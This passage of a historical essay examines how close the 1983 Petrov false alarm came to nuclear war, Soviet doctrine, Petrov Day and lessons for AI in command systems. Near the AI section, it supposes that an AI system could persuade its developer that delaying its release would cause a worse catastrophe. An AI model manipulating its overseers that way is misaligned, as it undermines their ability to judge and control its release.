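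This is good evidence that a false alarm could reach the General Staff without prompting steps towards war, but weaker evidence that the system caught mistakes in time. By Korobushin's figures, leaders who meant to launch on warning would have had to start deciding well before the last seven minutes. The false data also came from a radar site, and radar was supposed to catch the satellites' errors.

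In March 1979 the system treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Again nobody activated the launch procedure. In both cases, though, the operators' own actions had caused the alarm, so the cause was fairly quick to find. Petrov's crew, by contrast, checked their equipment and found nothing wrong.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This counts against Petrov's belief that an ordinary officer would have obeyed the machine. But the order was only to raise readiness, and it came unexpectedly. In a crisis, when officers were expecting such an order, many more of them would probably have obeyed.

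The best-known later case began on 25 January 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the early-warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorizing nuclear use, to talk to his commanders.

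Podvig doubts this. He found no disinterested source to confirm it, and he cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials didn't show Yeltsin how the terminal worked until the following day. Even if Yeltsin's story is true, there is no account of him issuing the preliminary command. Relations with the West were also far better in 1995 than in 1983, so the incident reveals little about how Andropov would have reacted.

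Four harmless false alarms are also limited evidence that the risk was low. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four false missile warnings, in 1978, 1979, 1983 and 1995, had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a launch. All four would still have passed harmlessly about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Podvig reports that false alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and a longer harmless record would be stronger evidence. But if most of those alarms came in calm periods, they would still be a poor guide to the risk in a crisis. The record is also biased towards harmless outcomes, because historians might not have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

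### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "how close was it?" as one question. If Petrov had confirmed the false alarm, a Soviet launch would still have required his superiors to believe it, and the leaders to issue the preliminary command and then fire before any explosion. The evidence is different for each step.

Even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his superiors had reasons to doubt it. The satellite picture showed no launch, the system was new, and Soviet officers were used to false warnings. Danilevich recalled that flocks of geese had caused some of them, and said that the military responded by involving several people in the decision. The superiors' calm that night is little evidence of how they would have reacted to a confirmed alarm, because Petrov soon told them that it was false. In the same 2022 post that denies a launch was possible, Podvig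 writes that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, it seems quite possible that they would have issued the preliminary command. The command launched nothing, and leaders who feared losing contact with their forces would have had a reason to issue it early. No one is known to have issued it in any of the other incidents, but in those cases the alarm apparently never convinced any top leader.

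Firing before an explosion is the least likely step, and the one on which the witnesses differ most. Khromov thought Soviet leaders might not have answered even a single nuclear explosion. Danilevich said they would have met to discuss what to do, despite their official threat to respond to any nuclear strike with everything they had. But Colonel General Makhmut Gareev, who oversaw training and readiness on the General Staff, told Hines that even an American strike on one or two warning radars would very likely have led to a massive Soviet launch, because the military would have taken it for the start of a general attack. Gareev was talking about real explosions, but his answer shows that Soviet generals might not have dismissed five missiles as too few to matter.

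Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of Petrov's superiors believing a confirmed alarm was one in ten. If they believed it, the chance of a preliminary command was also one in ten, and after that command, so was the chance of firing before any explosion. The chance of a launch would then be 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand, so war would have been very unlikely whatever Petrov said.

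If his report of a false alarm cut the chance that the warning was believed from one in ten to one in a hundred, the chance of a launch fell from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a reduction of 9 in 10,000. For the 1972 exercise, the General Staff estimated that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. If an American response to a mistaken Soviet launch had killed as many, Petrov's call would have saved an average of 72,000 lives (80 million × 0.0009), not counting anyone outside the Soviet Union. That would make the call extremely valuable, even though the Soviet Union would almost certainly not have launched anyway.

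The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each had a one-in-two chance, the risk would be one in eight, which is close to what Blair seems to have had in mind. The steps are also linked, because a frightened leadership would be more likely to take all three. Podvig's argument implies that the last probability is near zero, which would make the overall risk tiny however readily Petrov's superiors believed the alarm. Danilevich's testimony is a reason to raise that probability, though Korobushin's insistence on radar confirmation supports keeping it low for an alarm that came only from satellites.

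### Russian doctrine today

Russia now openly mentions launch on warning. Podvig reports that its 2020 doctrine allows for nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig accepts that the doctrine clearly points to the possibility of firing on early-warning data alone, and that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

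These documents are weak evidence of what Moscow intended in 1983. Russia published them about four decades later, when it had different radars and satellites. They are also partly messages to an adversary, and Podvig suggests that the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the response. Danilevich's account of the official threat of all-out retaliation shows that such statements could differ greatly from what Soviet officers expected to do. The phrase "reliable data" also leaves unclear whether an alarm from satellites alone would be enough, and a satellite alarm was all that Petrov's superiors had in September 1983.

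## What do Petrov Day and arguments about AI take from the story?

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, celebrate Petrov Day on 26 September each year. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also celebrate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed the holiday in a 2007 blog post, asking readers to take a minute "to not destroy the world".

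Yudkowsky told the story more carefully than many people who came after him. He wrote that Petrov sent messages declaring the alarm false, and that Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to go to war. But he also wrote that Soviet policy called for launch on warning, which Podvig and Khromov deny. And he presented Petrov's decision as a moral choice, a preference for not destroying the world, whereas Petrov told the Associated Press that he only had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Much of the later argument about what the holiday means comes from this difference between a moral choice and a technical judgement.

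### The button

In 2019 LessWrong's staff gave some users the power to take down the site's front page for a day by pressing a button. The exercise was meant to teach that a person who can destroy something valuable should leave it alone. In 2020 someone posing as an administrator tricked a user into entering the launch code, and the page went down.

The game is a poor model of Petrov's position, because he had no button and could only influence what his superiors believed. A LessWrong user with a working code could take down the front page alone, while even the General Secretary probably could not order a missile launch alone. The 2019 players also had no warning to assess, and assessing one was Petrov's whole task. The 2020 trick came closer to his situation by accident, because it depended on whether someone believed a false message.

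Some critics on LessWrong also thought it odd to honour Petrov by warning against acting alone, since he had trusted his own judgement over the computer's warning. Others said that if the point was that Petrov had resisted pressure, it was ironic for a crowd to dutifully leave a button alone for fear of what the others would think.

For the 2023 holiday, the organisers took up this disagreement and asked users to choose among several virtues that Petrov might represent. The choices included avoiding actions that could destroy the world, resisting social pressure, understanding a new situation quickly, and telling others accurately what one believes. The organisers noticed too late that the notices misspelled his name as "Petroy". They considered stopping the mailing but let it continue because they thought that working out whether a system was malfunctioning suited the day.

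### Which lesson fits Petrov?

The idea of avoiding destructive action fits Petrov's motives better than it fits the power he had. He may well have dreaded helping to start a war, as he says in the film about him, but he could not have started one on his own.

The story partly supports the lesson that people should trust their own judgement over protocol. Petrov decided the computer's alarm was false, and if he telephoned after the first signal, he didn't wait for the ten-minute equipment check. But assessing alarms was his job, and he gave his assessment to the command post that was supposed to receive it. His accounts conflict on whether the rules allowed him to use what the visual operators told him, so it's unclear whether he broke any rule in reaching his decision. He was reprimanded for logbook mistakes that were unrelated to that decision.

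The computer and its alarms put Petrov under a lot of pressure, but there is no evidence that anyone senior pushed him to confirm the attack. Rejecting the computer's warning was different from resisting a commander, and perhaps easier for an engineer who knew the system's faults.

Petrov's later account weakens the case for accurate reporting as the lesson of the story, though it otherwise seems the best fit because it takes the chain of command into account. A LessWrong user proposed this lesson shortly before the 2023 holiday, arguing that Petrov believed the alarm was false when he reported it as false. But Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. An officer who wanted to convey that would have told his superiors that he could not tell, or that he leaned towards a malfunction. If his later memory is right, he gave them a firmer answer than his evidence justified, though it was probably the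 more useful one.

Of the lessons people draw from the story, the value of getting one's bearings quickly has the fewest problems, though it is a less stirring reason for a holiday than saving the world. Petrov noticed that the alarm did not look like the attack he had been trained to expect, remembered that the system was new, and acted on both facts within minutes.

### When the warning is about AI

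One critic on LessWrong asked whether people who worry about AI should want more Petrovs. If a developer's tests indicate that a new system is dangerous, and the person in charge decides that the tests are wrong and releases it anyway, that person, like Petrov, has trusted their own judgement over an alarm.

Another participant replied that the useful comparison is between the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *M* the harm from dismissing a true warning, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Dismissing the warning is better when

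*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*

At Petrov's odds of 50-50, *p* and 1 − *p* are equal, so he should have dismissed the alarm if *M*, the harm from dismissing a real attack, was smaller than *F*, the harm from confirming a false one. *M* was probably smaller, because five real missiles would have killed a great many people whatever he reported, and the Soviet Union could still have retaliated. Confirming a false alarm would have added some risk, even if small, of a war that would kill tens of millions.

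The reasoning that supports Petrov's decision to dismiss an alarm may support heeding a warning about a dangerous AI system, because the greater harm may come from dismissing it. Acting on a false warning delays a product, while dismissing a true one might be catastrophic. If the second harm is 1,000 times the first, the developer should dismiss the warning only if the chance that it is true is below one in 1,001.

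The same participant saw a weakness in this rule. Someone who wants the system released, or the system itself, could persuade the developer that delay would cause an even worse catastrophe, which makes *F* larger, without showing that the system is safe. An AI company may be easy to persuade if it believes a reckless competitor is about to overtake it.

### How writers on AI tell the story

The story also appears in arguments for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, uses it to show how automated retaliation could turn an accident into a war. The paper says that Soviet protocol was to treat such a warning as a real attack, and that a counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on. It says that he judged the alarm false and ignored it, but that an AI in control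 could have started a nuclear war.

The first of these claims leaves out most of the procedure. Officers at several levels had to assess an alarm, and even the preliminary command required the political leadership's agreement. The claim about passing the alarm on is even less accurate, because the alarm very probably went up the chain automatically and no counterstrike followed. Petrov could have added his confirmation, but nobody knows how much weight his superiors would have given it. He didn't ignore the alarm either, since he telephoned to report that it was false.

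Whether an AI could have started a war depends on what it controlled. If it had replaced only Petrov and had wrongly confirmed the attack, its report would still have gone to officers who could check the satellite pictures and wait for radar. An AI with authority to launch would have replaced those officers and the political leaders too. That would be far more dangerous, but Petrov had no authority to launch, so his decision is poor evidence about giving it to an AI.

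Effective altruists have become more careful in describing the outcome of the incident than in describing whether Petrov followed procedure. *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023), a page on the Effective Altruism Forum for the fortieth anniversary, opens by saying that Petrov "might have prevented a nuclear war". It then says that he waited for corroborating evidence "instead of following procedure and reporting the alarm", but by his own account he was on the telephone within about two minutes.

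Some accounts still tell the story without caveats. Matey-Coste (2026), in *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day*, a newsletter post published the day before this year's holiday, writes that Petrov "was authoritatively informed that nuclear war had begun". The computer did give the detection its highest reliability rating, but the duty officer's job was to decide how far to trust such a rating. Calling the message authoritative therefore overlooks the judgement for which the post honours him.

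### Putin at Valdai

On 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin told the story at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum in Moscow for Russian and foreign experts. *Putin Recalls the Feat of Missile Officer Petrov*, from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), quotes the passage at length. Putin had been talking about AI systems that make decisions according to their own idea of what is expedient. He argued that people can't analyze information as fast as machines, but they have intuition and can make non-obvious decisions that sometimes turn out to be the only right ones.

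He then described the report of five American missiles. He told the audience that "any algorithm would have classified this as unambiguous grounds" for an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike, but an experienced officer doubted the signal. He added that with an AI in Petrov's place, everything could have turned out quite differently.

The choice of term is awkward for his argument. If Khromov was right that in such a strike the launch order waits for the first explosions, an alarm without explosions was grounds only for preparing to fire. Putin presumably meant the term in Danilevich's sense, a launch on early-warning data. His usage is slight evidence of how Russian officials use the term today and almost none of what orders were in force in 1983, when he was a KGB officer with no known part in nuclear planning.

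The speech is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war. Neither came from a new investigation of what happened in 1983, so they add little to the historical evidence.

Putin's "any algorithm" is too sweeping. Petrov's reasons were clear enough that a programmer could have written a rule to flag any alarm with so few missiles and no visible launch as doubtful. A rule to hold fire until radar confirms the attack would be even simpler, and Korobushin said Soviet officers followed a very similar one.

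But somebody would have had to think of the right rule beforehand. Oko's designers had tried to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors and still missed a case. Petrov did not know about the sunlight either, but he could doubt the result because he could compare it with things the program did not consider, such as what an American attack ought to look like. A modern AI system could make that comparison too, but it would be hard to know in advance that it would do so correctly in a situation nobody had tested.

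Russian news outlets credited Petrov, or an AI in his place, with powers that Putin's quoted words do not mention. The state broadcaster's website, Vesti (2026), wrote that Petrov "did not start the procedure" for a retaliatory strike, though only the General Staff could begin it. Zvezda (2026), the Defence Ministry's television channel, imagined an AI in his place believing the warning system and ordering Russian missiles to launch, an order no one in Petrov's post could have given. Vesti also noted that Russian forces in Ukraine already make active use of weapons with AI, but its example was drones that find unexploded munitions, which is far removed from nuclear command.

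### What kept the other alarms harmless?

Podvig concludes in his 2025 paper that false alarms did not lead to war mainly because the Soviet Union decided not to rely on launch on warning. Individual heroism plays little part in his explanation. Once planners had accepted that the country would absorb the first explosions, they could build delay into the procedure, which left time to discover errors.

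Podvig thinks the expectation that any nuclear war would follow a period of tension also helped. Bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons on board, and the military stored the warheads for shorter-range weapons separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. The same expectation made it easier for an officer to dismiss an unexpected alarm, and Podvig counts Petrov's judgement as an example.

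The last factor on Podvig's list is bad equipment. Operators knew that the warning system often malfunctioned, so they tended to read an ambiguous signal as another fault. Besides passing information along, they had to judge the wider situation and decide how far to trust their screens.

Operators' suspicion of their own warning system is a strange safety measure, and better technology could weaken it. Suppose a new system gives one false alarm in ten years where the old one gave several a year. The new system is better in almost every respect, but its operators will have much less practice in disbelieving it, and when the rare false alarm comes they will have good reason to think it real. An AI that is right nearly all the time could have the same effect. The benefit of fewer false alarms might still outweigh the loss of suspicion, but a designer who counted only the false alarms would miss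 part of the risk.

Podvig warns that complicated, tightly linked systems can fail in ways nobody predicts, and that operators can do only so much about these failures, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". He doesn't claim that institutions made the Soviet arsenal safe. Secrecy made it harder for one part of the nuclear complex to learn from another's mistakes, and Podvig cannot tell from the record whether the Soviet military learned from its false alarms at all.

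*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, by contrast emphasises individuals. Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani examined thirteen cases in which they thought nuclear weapons had come close to use, and concluded that individual judgement, often against protocol, had prevented disaster on several occasions. Petrov is a weaker example of disobedience than his place among these cases suggests, because he gave his opinion through the channel provided for it. But individual judgement still mattered within the Soviet chain of command, because a layer of checking protects nobody if the people in it approve whatever the layer below sends them.

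The two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. Soviet procedure let an officer report his doubts and gave his superiors time to consider them, but Petrov still had to have doubts and be willing to report them.

### Human judgement as one safeguard among several

If Petrov was only one of several safeguards, his story can't show that a human must always be the last barrier against nuclear war. It still supports the narrower argument that the checks on a warning should not all fail for the same reason.

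The satellite's software, the visual picture, the ground radars and an engineer's knowledge of the program could each be wrong, but sunlight on clouds was unlikely to make them all wrong at once. If one AI system interpreted the satellite data, advised the army's command post and briefed the General Staff, there would still be people at every level, but they might all be relying on the same mistake. In the earlier illustration with three one-in-ten chances, the risk would rise from one in a thousand to nearly one in ten if everyone accepted the machine's judgement.

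Human checks can fail too. Human error caused the false alarm of January 1978 and contributed to the shooting down of the Korean airliner. An AI system trained to recognise reflected sunlight might have prevented Petrov's false alarm. Such a system could make the overall process safer if it served as an additional check, with its own sensors and no power to approve a launch.

Officials sometimes promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the machine's recommendation. Petrov was well equipped to question the computer because he had worked on the warning software, could ask operators who were looking at a different kind of evidence, and could telephone his superiors to disagree with it. A person with thirty seconds, no second source and no idea how the system works would also count as a human in the loop, but would probably agree with the machine.

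The value of such a person also depends on how leaders plan to respond to a warning. If they intend to wait for explosions, they have a good chance of discovering that an officer has wrongly confirmed an alarm. Under launch on warning, they may have only the few minutes that Korobushin allowed for a decision, and much less chance of catching the error. Putin's example would therefore apply more strongly to a Russia that really had adopted launch on warning than to the Soviet Union that Podvig describes.
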